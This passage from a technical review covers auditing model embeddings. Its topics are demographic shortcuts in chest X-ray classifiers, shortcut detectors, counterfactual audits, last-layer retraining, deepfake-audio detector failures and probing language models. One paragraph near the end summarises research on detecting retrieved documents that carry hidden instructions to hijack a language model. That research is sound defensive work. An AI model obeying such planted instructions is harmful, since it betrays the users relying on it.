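| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.383 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 | 2 | 0.347 |
| Age | 0.555 (variance explained) | 0.012 | 3 | 0.226 |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 0.009 | 5 | 0.282 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.0015 | 14 | 0.237 |
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 | 21 | 0.091 |
| Smoking history | 0.649 | below 0.001 | 24 | 0.109 |

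Sex was easy to decode, but removing it had almost no effect on the predictions, while removing heart failure, which was harder to decode, affected them most. Across all 1,440 combinations, the association between attribute and finding accounted for 50.6% of the variation in dependence. Among attributes with two values, encoding strength explained less than one additional percentage point. The ranking of the attributes was also nearly the same across the six encoders, although they differed in architecture and training.

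An auditor could therefore use hospital records alone to predict roughly which attributes will show high dependence, without extracting any embeddings. Kim and colleagues recommend calculating the odds ratios first and examining the attributes with the largest ones. The ratios should come from the hospital that will use the model, because the direction of the relationship held for nine of the ten findings but its strength often differed. For four findings, a formula fitted to the other nine predicted dependence less accurately than a constant would have.

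### How dependence can overstate use

Part of the link between odds ratios and dependence follows from the method itself. Suppose an embedding has a single coordinate that averages 2 for patients with fluid in the lungs and 0 for all others, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Half of the patients have heart failure, and fluid is present in 80% of those with heart failure and 20% of those without. The coordinate responds only to the fluid, so it contains no other information about heart failure.

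A classifier can still decode heart failure from this coordinate with an AUROC of 0.75, because fluid is more common in patients with heart failure. The coordinate averages 1.6 for these patients and 0.4 for the others. Subtracting each group's average reduces the AUROC for detecting fluid from 0.92 to 0.79. The measured dependence is therefore 0.13, even though the model never used heart failure as a cue, because residualisation also removed some of the fluid signal.

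Kim and colleagues describe dependence as an association, not proof that a model relies on the attribute. Heart failure often causes visible changes in the chest, so its high dependence may simply mean that the classifier detects those changes. A high value is a reason to investigate further, perhaps by intervening on the model's activations.

Dependence can also understate an attribute's importance if other attributes carry the same signal, because removing only that attribute leaves part of the signal in place. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, the AUROC fell by 0.026, whereas the losses from removing each one separately added up to 0.045.

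### Gaps that removal does not close

Kim and colleagues then tested whether removing attributes narrows the gaps in AUROC between sexes and between age groups. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age left these gaps almost unchanged. The average gap grew by 0.0003, and the gap narrowed in 58 of 120 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance.

The gap for race is the highest AUROC among four groups (White, Black, Asian and other) minus the lowest. It averaged 0.069 across nine encoders, while removing race reduced the overall AUROC by only 0.0015. These numbers measure different things, so their difference in size doesn't prove that they are unrelated. Measuring the gap again after removing race is a better test. In the six encoders tested this way, removing race changed the average gap from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079,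 as did removing all three attributes.

Some of the 0.069 gap is probably noise. If four groups have the same true AUROC and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the highest estimate will exceed the lowest by about 0.06 on average. Kim and colleagues included groups with as few as 30 images, and the groups' average AUROCs across findings were nearly equal, between 0.752 and 0.767. The confidence interval for the gap, 0.027 to 0.183, excludes zero, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because the highest value minus the lowest can never be negative. Shuffling the race labels between patients and recomputing the gap would show how much of it arises by chance.

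### Why the choice of error measure matters

These results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, who found larger gaps in models with stronger encoding and could narrow the gaps during training. The results may differ because the studies measured different gaps. Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a fixed threshold, while Kim and colleagues' removal experiments compared AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

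Suppose a classifier uses one coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 and flags every patient whose value is above 1. Men and women are equally common and half of each group is ill, but women's values are 0.3 lower than men's.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average for healthy patients | 0 | −0.3 |
| Average for ill patients | 2 | 1.7 |
| Ill patients missed | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 15.9% | 9.7% |
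| AUROC within the group | 0.921 | 0.921 |

The model misses many more ill women than ill men, yet the gap in AUROC is zero because ill and healthy patients are equally far apart in both groups. Removing sex by residualisation moves the two groups to the same position. If the threshold stays at 1, the model then misses 19.8% of ill patients in each group. The gap in AUROC remains zero, and the overall AUROC barely changes, from 0.919 to 0.921. An auditor who looked only at AUROC would find no dependence on sex, even though removing it eliminated the difference in missed diagnoses.

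The real models may not behave like this example, but Kim and colleagues did find larger gaps between groups at a fixed threshold than in AUROC. For age and race, the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged differed by 0.14 to 0.17 between groups, while AUROC differed by 0.05 to 0.07. Their removal results therefore do not show whether residualisation would narrow the gaps that patients experience when a hospital uses a single threshold.

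Yang and colleagues also trained whole networks to detect disease and compared many networks for the same attribute, whereas Kim and colleagues used frozen encoders and compared many attributes within each. So stronger encoding of age could be a warning sign when comparing two versions of a disease model, even if encoding strength is a poor way to rank age against heart failure.

### What linear removal leaves behind

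Residualisation makes the group averages equal, but groups with the same average can still differ. If one coordinate is 0 for women and −1 or +1 with equal probability for men, both groups average 0. A nonlinear classifier can still separate them perfectly, although a linear one can't reliably. After Kim and colleagues removed the linear signal, a small neural network still decoded sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. Removing the linear signal therefore shows how much a linear readout depends on an attribute, but a nonlinear or fine-tuned readout might still use it.

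The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the test with a nonlinear method for five attributes. Predictions again depended most on heart failure and age, and least on sex and race. The ranking is therefore less likely to be an artefact of linear removal, although some demographic signal remained in this test too.

The data have further limits. All the images in the main analysis came from one hospital, and many of its patients were in intensive or emergency care. A partial check on CheXpert again found that removing race had little effect and that a racial gap remained, but it couldn't test the results for diagnoses because the CheXpert data lack the necessary records. The MIMIC-CXR records also count a diagnosis from any admission, so some patients may have developed heart failure after their X-ray. In other cases, the X-ray may have led to the diagnosis. Excluding diagnoses that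 doctors can make from images hardly changed the relationship between odds ratios and dependence, so this circularity probably doesn't explain the relationship.

### False alarms from embedding detectors

The studies above measure a known attribute with one or two methods. ShortKit-ML, the April 2026 preprint by Cajas and colleagues, instead combines many detectors of possible shortcuts. The researchers tested 12 of them on synthetic embeddings in which a few coordinates differed between two groups by a chosen amount. The null datasets mentioned earlier had no such difference.

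Three detectors fired on every null dataset: a PCA search for a "bias direction", a search for small sets of coordinates sufficient for a prediction, and a comparison of how often each group receives a positive prediction. Others failed only in larger embeddings. A detector based on distances between groups fired on all null data with 256 or more coordinates, and one based on frequency patterns did so with 512.

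Requiring at least 7 of the 12 detectors to agree removed all false alarms on the synthetic data. This threshold also missed the weakest shortcut, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which only five detectors flagged. The number of detectors that agreed reached eight at a difference of 0.8 and stayed there for larger differences.

The seven-vote requirement is less demanding than it looks, because the detectors don't provide 12 independent votes. Four of them never fired on these data, however strong the shortcut, and three always did, so reaching seven votes required four of the remaining five to fire. With 512 coordinates, two of those five also fired on every null dataset, so two more votes would have been enough to cause a false alarm. An auditor using such a toolkit should run it on null data with the same number of patients and coordinates as the real embeddings, and drop the detectors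 that always fire.

On chest X-ray embeddings from two hospitals, between 5 and 8 of 13 detectors flagged sex, age or race. Excluding the three detectors that always fired reduces this to 2 to 5 out of 10, which Cajas and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. The frequency detector still contributed to most of those counts, although it had fired on all null data with fewer coordinates than the 768 in some of these embeddings.

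Detectors can also miss attributes that are present. The toolkit's probes detected sex in most chest X-ray encoders but never detected race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the embeddings represent race more weakly or less linearly. But Kim and colleagues decoded race with linear probes at an average AUROC of 0.83, using 182,084 images from Black and White patients. Cajas and colleagues had only about 1,300 to 2,000 images per collection, combined all non-White patients into one group for MIMIC-CXR, and reduced each result to detected or not detected. These differences could by themselves explain the missed detections.

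### Changing the attribute in the image

Another way to test dependence is to change the attribute in the image and see whether the prediction changes. Researchers use a generative model to create this counterfactual image, since no real image exists of the same patient with a different racial identity. The approach resembles the perturbation tests, except that the change is meant to affect one attribute and leave everything else, including signs of disease, the same.

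Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) built an image generator for this purpose in *AI alignment in medical imaging*. An encoder turns each X-ray into a compressed representation, and a second network shifts that representation to remove information about self-reported race. A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, then produces versions of the X-ray for each racial group. The auditor runs the disease classifier on all the versions and tests whether its predictions differ systematically.

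The method needs only the audited model's predictions, because the embeddings it uses come from the generator. An auditor could therefore apply it to a commercial model without access to the model's internals.

The researchers first tested it on 1,000 classifiers trained on synthetic data, for which they could calculate the true effect of changing the attribute. The method flagged 96.1% of the biased classifiers and 22.0% of those nearly unaffected by the attribute. Some of the flags in the second group may have been correct, because a classifier counted as nearly unaffected even if the attribute made a difference in up to 20% of cases.

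For 100 classifiers on each of two real X-ray collections, the method flagged about 96% of strongly biased models and 15% of the least biased ones. These figures are less convincing than those from synthetic data. The true effect of changing a patient's race is unknown, so Ma and colleagues estimated each model's bias using representations from their own generator. An error in the generator could therefore affect both the test and the bias estimates used to judge it.

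They therefore checked the generator in several ways. A separate classifier recognised the intended race in 89% to 94% of generated images. Another classifier, trained to tell real images from generated ones, had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. On CheXpert, a small neural network probe decoded race from the original representation with an AUROC of 0.89, which fell to 0.52 after the second network shifted the representation. This removed race more thoroughly than linear residualisation did in the study by Kim and colleagues, although the probe here was trained on only 3,000 images.

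None of these checks proves that the generator changed only race. If Black patients in the training data more often had portable X-rays, for example, the generator might also make the image look like a portable X-ray. A change in the classifier's prediction would then show a dependence on equipment. The generator might also add or erase a faint sign of disease, which the general checks on image quality could miss. Ma and colleagues recommend that radiologists inspect the images.

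An auditor should also regenerate each image with the patient's race unchanged, as a control. If these control images change 3% of predictions and the counterfactual ones change 5%, most of the effect comes from regenerating the image rather than from changing the patient's race.

Statistical significance isn't enough here either, so the p-value should be reported with the number of predictions that change in each direction. Suppose that changing race turns 60 of 10,000 predictions from negative to positive and 30 from positive to negative. The difference of 30 is about three times its standard error, so a simple paired test gives a significant result, even though fewer than 1% of predictions changed. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel, as they do in accuracy, so the result may not be significant even if many predictions change.

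### Three questions to answer separately

An audit of a sensitive attribute can combine these methods by asking three questions, each with its own control.

| Question | Measurement | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Is the attribute encoded? | Linear and nonlinear probes on held-out patients | Shuffled attribute labels; an encoder trained on one group, if available |
| Do predictions depend on it? | Loss of AUROC and change in error rates after residualisation; changed predictions on counterfactual images | Residualisation with a shuffled attribute; images regenerated with the original attribute |
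| Do groups fare differently? | AUROC, missed cases and false alarms for each group at the threshold in use | Shuffled group labels; confidence intervals for each group |

The third question is a sensible place to start because it concerns patients most directly and requires only outputs and group labels. If there is a gap, the other two questions help explain it. When an attribute is encoded but removing it changes neither the predictions nor the gap, the auditor should look for other causes, such as small samples, unreliable labels or different rates of disease. Kim and colleagues reported that rates of some findings differed by up to 20 percentage points between racial groups. Removing the attribute from the embedding would be unlikely to fix a gap with such causes and might make the model worse.

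If removing the attribute narrows the gap between groups, the auditor has a reason to change the readout or retrain the encoder, but must check whether removal made anything else worse. Yang and colleagues found that models with smaller differences between groups in error rates for "no finding" tended to have larger differences in calibration.

Testing whether a model encodes an attribute is useful even if the model has no fairness gap, because a model that is fair at one hospital may be unfair at another. Yang and colleagues compared models' fairness on MIMIC-CXR and on X-rays from other institutions for 16 combinations of disease label and attribute. In five of them, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data. The models that stayed fairest in new settings often encoded less demographic information, so measuring encoding can help an auditor choose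 between models whose gaps look equally small at the original hospital.

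## Locating a failure in the representation, the readout or the threshold

A high error rate on new data can have three causes, and each needs a different repair. If the encoder has lost the information that distinguishes the classes, it needs retraining. If the information is still in the embedding but the readout gives it the wrong weights, a new readout is enough. If the model still ranks the inputs correctly but its threshold is wrong, moving the threshold fixes the problem.

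### Same error rate, different repairs

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and the readout predicts class one whenever the first coordinate is above 0. The classes are equally common, and within each class both coordinates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, the class averages on the first coordinate are +2 and −2, so the model is wrong 2.3% of the time. The table shows three ways new data could raise the model's error rate to 25%.

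| | Misplaced threshold | Wrong readout weights | Lost information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages, first coordinate | +4 and 0 | +0.67 and −0.67 | +0.67 and −0.67 |
| Class averages, second coordinate | 0 and 0 | +1.88 and −1.88 | 0 and 0 |
| Error rate before any repair | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| AUROC of the model's own score | 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUROC of a linear probe on the embedding | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.83 |
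| Error rate with the best threshold | 2.3% | 25% | 25% |
| Error rate with a new readout | 2.3% | 2.3% | 25% |

An auditor who has only the model's scores and some correct labels can recognise the misplaced threshold, because the scores still rank the inputs almost perfectly. But the scores look the same whether the fault is in the readout or the encoder. The auditor needs the embeddings to see that a new readout would fix the first of these faults but not help with the second.

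### The order of the tests

The auditor needs labelled examples from the new setting. One part of them serves for calibration and the other for testing, and no patient or speaker should appear in both. The tests then go from diagnosis to increasingly large repairs:

1. Train a linear probe on the calibration embeddings and compute its AUROC on the test part.
2. Keep the readout, choose the threshold that works best on the calibration part, and measure the error rate on the test part.
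3. Keep the encoder, fit a new readout on the calibration part, and measure the error rate on the test part again.
4. Compare the error that remains with the model's error rate on its original data.

The probe must use the vectors that the readout receives. An earlier layer may contain more information about the class, but a new readout can't recover anything that later layers have discarded. In a model with more than two classes, adding a separate constant to each class's score is the equivalent of moving the threshold.

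With two classes, a refitted readout is a linear probe, so the first and third tests don't provide independent evidence. They measure the AUROC and the error rate of nearly the same classifier. The AUROC shows how well a linear readout can rank the inputs, while the error rate shows whether the repaired model is good enough to use.

A poor probe result doesn't prove that the encoder has lost the information. The calibration set may be too small, or the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't use, as patients' sex was after residualisation. Some of the remaining error may come from wrong labels or from inputs that nobody could classify. The error left after a refit therefore doesn't predict how much retraining the encoder would help.

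### Retraining only the last layer

Research on shortcuts made refitting the readout a standard repair. In 2020, Menon and colleagues tried retraining the classifier and correcting its threshold, but they reused the training data. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied models that perform badly when a familiar shortcut points to the wrong class. They found that retraining on held-out data works much better.

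Replacing the backgrounds in test images can show whether a bird classifier's encoder is at fault. In the Waterbirds training data, only 240 of 4,795 birds appear on a background that doesn't match their habitat. A standard model reached 73.8% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, but 93.7% with plain grey backgrounds. For a model trained without any mismatched birds, the same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. Both encoders could represent the birds well, but the readouts had given too much weight to the background.

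The researchers then discarded the readout and trained a new one on held-out examples, with the same number from each group. They did this ten times with different balanced samples and averaged the weights. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining on two image datasets and two text datasets.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
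| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (how two sentences relate) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell on all four datasets because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, and the shortcut works for most of that data. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the repair.

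A new readout can't always undo a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder-to-classify image in the bottom half. When the digit perfectly predicted the label during training, a new readout could still distinguish coats from dresses in the bottom half, but it couldn't reliably distinguish cars from trucks. A new readout may also undo a shortcut only partly. An ImageNet model followed shape for 21.4% of images whose texture and shape conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

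Later work shows that the result depends on how well the held-out data are balanced between groups. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied this balance and found that last-layer retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Researchers had earlier reported gains even when both datasets had the same imbalance. In those experiments, weighting or sampling choices had improved the balance indirectly, or the comparison model had used a poor method of balancing the classes. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues had first suspected that neural collapse explained the gains, but they found little sign of it even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

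Refitting the readout on unbalanced calibration data can therefore fail even if the embedding contains all the necessary information. If 95% of the calibration birds appear on their usual background, the background still predicts the label, and the new readout will probably rely on it again. The auditor should rebalance the calibration data before concluding that the encoder is at fault.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) report that on medical data, last-layer retraining can improve accuracy for the worst group but leaves models susceptible to shortcuts. The auditor should test for the shortcut again after retraining, since a smaller gap between groups doesn't prove that the model has stopped using it.

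### Two detectors of fake speech

Gavin Lee (2026) applied the whole sequence of tests to two audio deepfake detectors in *Watching the Wrong Thing*, a project report posted on a forum. It is one author's work on two models and was not peer reviewed, so its numbers are best read as a worked example.

The detectors, AASIST and SSL-AASIST, classify about four seconds of audio as real or fake speech. Both turn the recording into a 160-coordinate embedding and apply a linear readout. They share most of their later design, but AASIST processes the raw sound with 70 fixed frequency filters, while SSL-AASIST uses a large pretrained speech encoder. AASIST has about 298,000 parameters in total, and SSL-AASIST has about 318 million.

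Both detectors were trained on the ASVspoof2019 collection. On recordings from the newer ASVspoof5, AASIST rejected 70.2% of the real speech as fake, and SSL-AASIST rejected 57.6%. Judging by these error rates, the two failures looked alike. Lee then ran the tests, using calibration data to choose thresholds and fit readouts, and held-out data to measure errors.

| | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
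| Probe AUROC on the original collection | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Probe AUROC on the new collection | 0.859 | 0.996 |
| Error rate before any repair | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| Error rate after moving the threshold | 28.9% | 4.2% |
| Errors removed by moving the threshold | 23% | 85% |
| Error rate after refitting the readout | 23.0% | 3.0% |
| Errors removed by refitting the readout | 39% | 90% |

SSL-AASIST failed mainly because its threshold was misplaced. On the new recordings, it gave both real and fake speech a very low probability of being real, but real speech still scored higher. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.0003 separated them. Model B failed in the same way when a new scanner shifted every input, which reduced its accuracy to 50%.

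AASIST had problems with its representation, readout and threshold. Moving the threshold helped a little, and a new readout helped more, but 23.0% of its answers were still wrong. The probe's AUROC of 0.859 suggests that much of the class information never reached the readout. The original readout's AUROC was only 0.776, so it also made poor use of the information it received.

A probe on an earlier AASIST layer had a higher AUROC, 0.881. Based on that layer, Lee would have expected a new readout to remove 48% of the errors, but it removed 39%, so the probe belongs on the readout's own input.

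A new two-class readout has only 161 numbers that affect the decision, 160 weights and one constant, because only the difference between the two scores matters. Retraining SSL-AASIST's encoder would have meant adjusting hundreds of millions of parameters to fix a problem that was mostly in one number.

An auditor could have diagnosed SSL-AASIST's problem without embeddings, using only its scores and the correct labels. Researchers often compare such detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects real speech as often as it accepts fake speech. SSL-AASIST's equal error rate was 4.2%, but its error rate across the new collection was 28.8% at the threshold it actually used. That difference points to the threshold as the problem. The embeddings were more useful for AASIST, because they showed that a new readout would help but would not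 be enough.

Lee didn't retrain either encoder, so it is unknown how much of AASIST's remaining error retraining would remove. The speech encoder in SSL-AASIST was trained on a collection that also supplied the real speech in ASVspoof5. The 0.996 may partly reflect this overlap, and the embedding might perform less well on speech from other sources.

### Confidence against internal monitors

Lee had set out to show that a detector's internal activations reveal its errors better than its confidence does. To test this, he fitted Mahalanobis monitors at several layers. A Mahalanobis monitor measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class centroid, taking into account how widely the classes normally vary in each direction. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the method for neural networks. For an embedding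 h, class centroids μ_k and a within-class covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

d² = min over k of (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ plays the same role as in LDA. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the method as inspired by LDA. In the earlier brightness example, the standard deviation within a class was 10 for brightness and 0.3 for the class coordinate. An image 3 units from its centroid therefore has a distance of 0.3 if it differs in brightness and 10 if it differs along the class coordinate. The monitor raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a chosen threshold.

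On ordinary recordings from the original collection, confidence predicted AASIST's errors with an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.659 for the best internal monitor. Lee's first analysis gave the opposite result because it tested confidence only on successful attacks, meaning altered recordings that fooled the detector. These attacks had by definition pushed the score across the boundary, so selecting them biased the test against confidence.

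In larger comparisons of methods for predicting errors, confidence has also been hard to beat. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that no widely used method outperformed it across a range of realistic failures in image classification. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reached a similar result on many medical datasets, in a comparison that included scores computed from intermediate layers.

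Confidence failed to predict errors on the new collection, though, and the usual measure partly hid this. AASIST's confidence had an AUROC of 0.656 for predicting errors, but 702 of the 766 errors were real recordings that the detector had rejected. When nearly all errors belong to one class, a score can seem to predict errors just by distinguishing that class from the other. Among real recordings alone, the AUROC was 0.339, worse than chance. AASIST was on average more confident when it wrongly rejected real speech than when it correctly accepted it.

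The average confidence in these false rejections was 0.929, so sending uncertain cases to a person would have caught few of them. For SSL-AASIST, the AUROC was 0.866 overall but only 0.582 among real recordings. Computing the AUROC separately for each class requires no embeddings and would have exposed the problem in both detectors.

### Choosing the right false alarms

Lee also used the monitors to detect attacks. Small changes calculated to fool AASIST flipped its prediction for 91.9% of the recordings, while random noise of the same strength flipped it for 0.09%. A monitor on AASIST's final embedding distinguished attacked recordings from untouched ones with an AUROC of 0.987.

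That comparison is too easy, because recordings in use are often compressed or noisy. The monitor's AUROC fell to 0.851 against 13,685 harmlessly processed recordings, most with added noise and the rest with MP3 compression or resampling. A threshold set on untouched recordings flagged 73% of the processed ones.

The 73% mostly reflects a badly chosen threshold, since the monitor still has some ability to recognise attacks (AUROC 0.851). With a threshold that flagged 5% of MP3 recordings, it caught 60.8% of attacks. Even that could be impractical where attacks are rare. If one recording in 1,000 is an attack and the rest resemble the MP3 recordings, the monitor raises about 82 false alarms for each attack it catches.

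The choice of comparison recordings also changed which detector seemed easier to monitor. Against untouched recordings, the AASIST monitor had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.823 for a monitor on a late layer of SSL-AASIST. Against processed recordings, the SSL-AASIST monitor did better, with 0.920 compared with 0.851. All the recordings were studio quality, so either monitor could do worse on audio from telephone lines, cheap microphones or noisy rooms.

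### Accurate probes that point the wrong way

A probe can show that a new readout would have enough information to work with. But the probe's weights may not be the direction that the original model uses, and Lee's audit shows why.

At one intermediate layer of AASIST, Lee computed the class-mean direction from real to fake speech. Adding it to the activations of a real recording cut the detector's probability of real speech from 0.997 to 0.015. Subtracting it from those of a fake recording raised the probability from 0.107 to 0.885. A linear probe at the same layer was 98.8% accurate, but moving activations along its direction had almost no effect on the output. When Lee moved a real recording's activations equally far along each direction, the probability ended at 0.033 for the class-mean direction, 0.997 for the probe's and 0.999 for a random one.

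Lee repeated the test at other layers and in SSL-AASIST, excluding one setting in which a random direction also flipped the prediction. In two of the remaining six settings, moving along the class-mean direction flipped the prediction, but moving along the probe's direction never did. In three others, both directions flipped it, but the move along the probe's direction had to be 1.8 to 2.5 times as long. In the sixth, neither direction flipped it.

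For example, suppose an embedding has the coordinates c + n and n, where c is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and n is noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The later layers add the two coordinates, which gives c + 2n and an error rate of about 5%. A probe can instead subtract the second coordinate from the first, which removes the noise and leaves exactly c.

The probe's direction is therefore (1, −1). Moving an embedding along it raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum and the model's prediction stay the same. The class-mean direction is (1, 0), and moving along it changes the sum. The two directions have a cosine of 0.71, so the angle between them wouldn't reveal that the probe's direction has no effect on the prediction. In the AASIST layer, the cosine between the probe and class-mean directions was 0.391, far above the typical 0.09 for a random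 direction.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had found the same tendency in language models. Class-mean directions distinguished true from false statements about as accurately as other probes, but moving activations along them had more effect on the models' answers. Marks and Tegmark explain that a trained probe tilts away from the class-mean direction to avoid interference from other features.

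Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this tilt with a series of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to that of LDA, and a very large one gives the class-mean direction. They tested how well each direction detected truthfulness or positive sentiment in three language models, and how strongly adding it changed the models' behaviour. To make the comparison fair, they scaled each step to disturb unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that worked best for changing behaviour were closer to the class-mean direction than those that worked best for detection.

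Probe weights also depend more on the sample than class-mean directions do. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), five versions of each probe differed only in which part of the data they left out. The two least similar versions typically had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for class-mean directions from the same data. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that restricting a probe to directions with a strong effect on later layers made it much better at changing behaviour and hardly worse at detection.

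Moving activations along a class-mean direction doesn't always change a model's outputs as intended either. *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that class-mean directions made language models wrongly associate at least 11 of 12 neutral objects with a desert or an ocean, but that the direction for a malicious instruction flipped none of the answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), seven kinds of direction, including class-mean directions, changed a model's outputs without improving them as intended. To claim that a model uses a direction, an auditor has to move the activations along it and compare the effect with that of moving them the same distance in random directions.

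### Findings that did not carry over

Lee asked the same nine questions about both detectors. Only three answers were fully the same for both: confidence predicted errors on the original collection, the activations still contained evidence of fake speech after an attack had changed the output, and some layer had a direction that controlled the prediction. One answer held only under some conditions, and three were opposite for the two detectors, including the cause of the failure on new data. The remaining two questions did not apply to SSL-AASIST. For example, Lee could ask which frequencies AASIST relied on, but SSL-AASIST has no units that correspond to particular frequencies.

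The clearest reversal was in the readout. The 160 coordinates form five blocks of 32, and because the readout is linear, each block's contribution to the gap between the classes can be calculated exactly. Blocks that record maximum values contributed 8% of the gap in AASIST and 62% in SSL-AASIST. Someone who studied only AASIST might have mistaken its pattern for a property of the design the two models share.

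Two models are too few to establish how often findings carry over in general, and some of the SSL-AASIST results come from a single training seed. However, *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. It compared three detectors with similar performance on ASVspoof5 and found that they relied on different cues, including the parts of a recording without speech, flaws in individual speech sounds and the overall frequency spectrum. It confirmed this by masking those cues and observing the effect on the predictions. An auditor therefore needs to repeat the diagnosis for each model, even when two models share a design and fail on the same recordings.

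## Applying embedding analysis to language models

Most of the models discussed so far choose from a fixed list of answers. A language model that writes free text has no such list, so there are no class centroids to compare and no single boundary for an embedding to cross. The model also computes an embedding for every token it reads or writes, and an auditor can't blur a sentence gradually, as they could a photograph. The auditor therefore has to decide which texts to compare, which token's embedding to extract and what counts as a small change.

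A language model still has a readout, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, while the embedding has perhaps a few thousand coordinates. The readout therefore usually has no null space, and almost any movement of the final embedding changes some token's score. But most tokens are irrelevant to the auditor's question. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, only the part of the movement that changes the gap between the "Yes" and "No" scores matters.

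### Contrast sets instead of classes

A contrast set consists of two groups of prompts that differ in the property under study and are otherwise as similar as possible. The auditor can treat the two groups as classes and compute a class-mean direction between them or train a linear probe.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses contrast sets of factual and non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was true, and the researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand. "Yes" and "no" were then correct equally often. If "yes" were instead the correct answer to 80% of the questions, a probe that detected only the word "yes" would be 80% accurate without any information about factuality.

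Matching the groups is harder when one of them contains extra text. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and poisoned prompts in six language models. Each prompt combined a user's request with a retrieved document, and in the poisoned prompts the document contained a hidden instruction. In Mistral 7B, LDA distinguished the two kinds of prompt with 99.5% accuracy at the first layer and 100% at the four later layers tested.

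The first-layer result is a reason for caution. The model has done very little processing at that point, so differences in vocabulary or length may be enough to separate the groups. An auditor could check this by adding harmless text of the same length and style to the clean documents.

Fay and colleagues used persistent homology, mainly to describe how an attack changes the shape of a set of embeddings. Their shape measurements separated clean from poisoned sets perfectly at every layer tested, but each test case was a sample of 4,096 embeddings. LDA was almost as accurate at classifying single prompts, which is harder and more useful for catching an attack.

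### Which token to read

In a decoder-only model, the type behind most chatbots, a token's embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it. The word "since" therefore has the same embedding in "I have lived here since Monday" and "I have lived here since it is cheap", although its meaning differs. In encoder models such as BERT, the embedding also depends on the tokens that follow, so it can differ between the two sentences.

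For decoder-only models, auditors often use the embedding of the prompt's last token because only that embedding can reflect the whole prompt. In a chat, the last token is usually the same formatting token for every prompt, so any difference between two embeddings comes from the text before it.

The embedding at the last token of the prompt represents the model's state before it answers. Lampinen and colleagues wanted to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question, including answers the model would never give. They therefore supplied the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and extracted the embedding at that word instead. This also kept the wording constant, whereas the answers in the vision-language experiments by Wani and colleagues were freely worded.

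### Perturbing text

An auditor can build a scale of severity for text, which has no natural one, from paraphrases, added context or successive turns of a conversation. Someone has to check that each paraphrase preserves the correct answer, because replacing one word can reverse it. Added context needs a control of the same length, such as the invented words that Zhang and colleagues put in front of benchmark questions. Otherwise, an effect of length could be mistaken for an effect of content.

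In a conversation, the number of turns replaces severity. After each turn, the auditor asks the test question in a copy of the conversation, so that the question can't influence later turns. For the output-only comparison, the auditor asks it several times and records how often each answer occurs.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues used this approach to test whether a probe for factual answers keeps working as a conversation develops. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B. They trained a logistic regression on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and summarised its performance with a margin:

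margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

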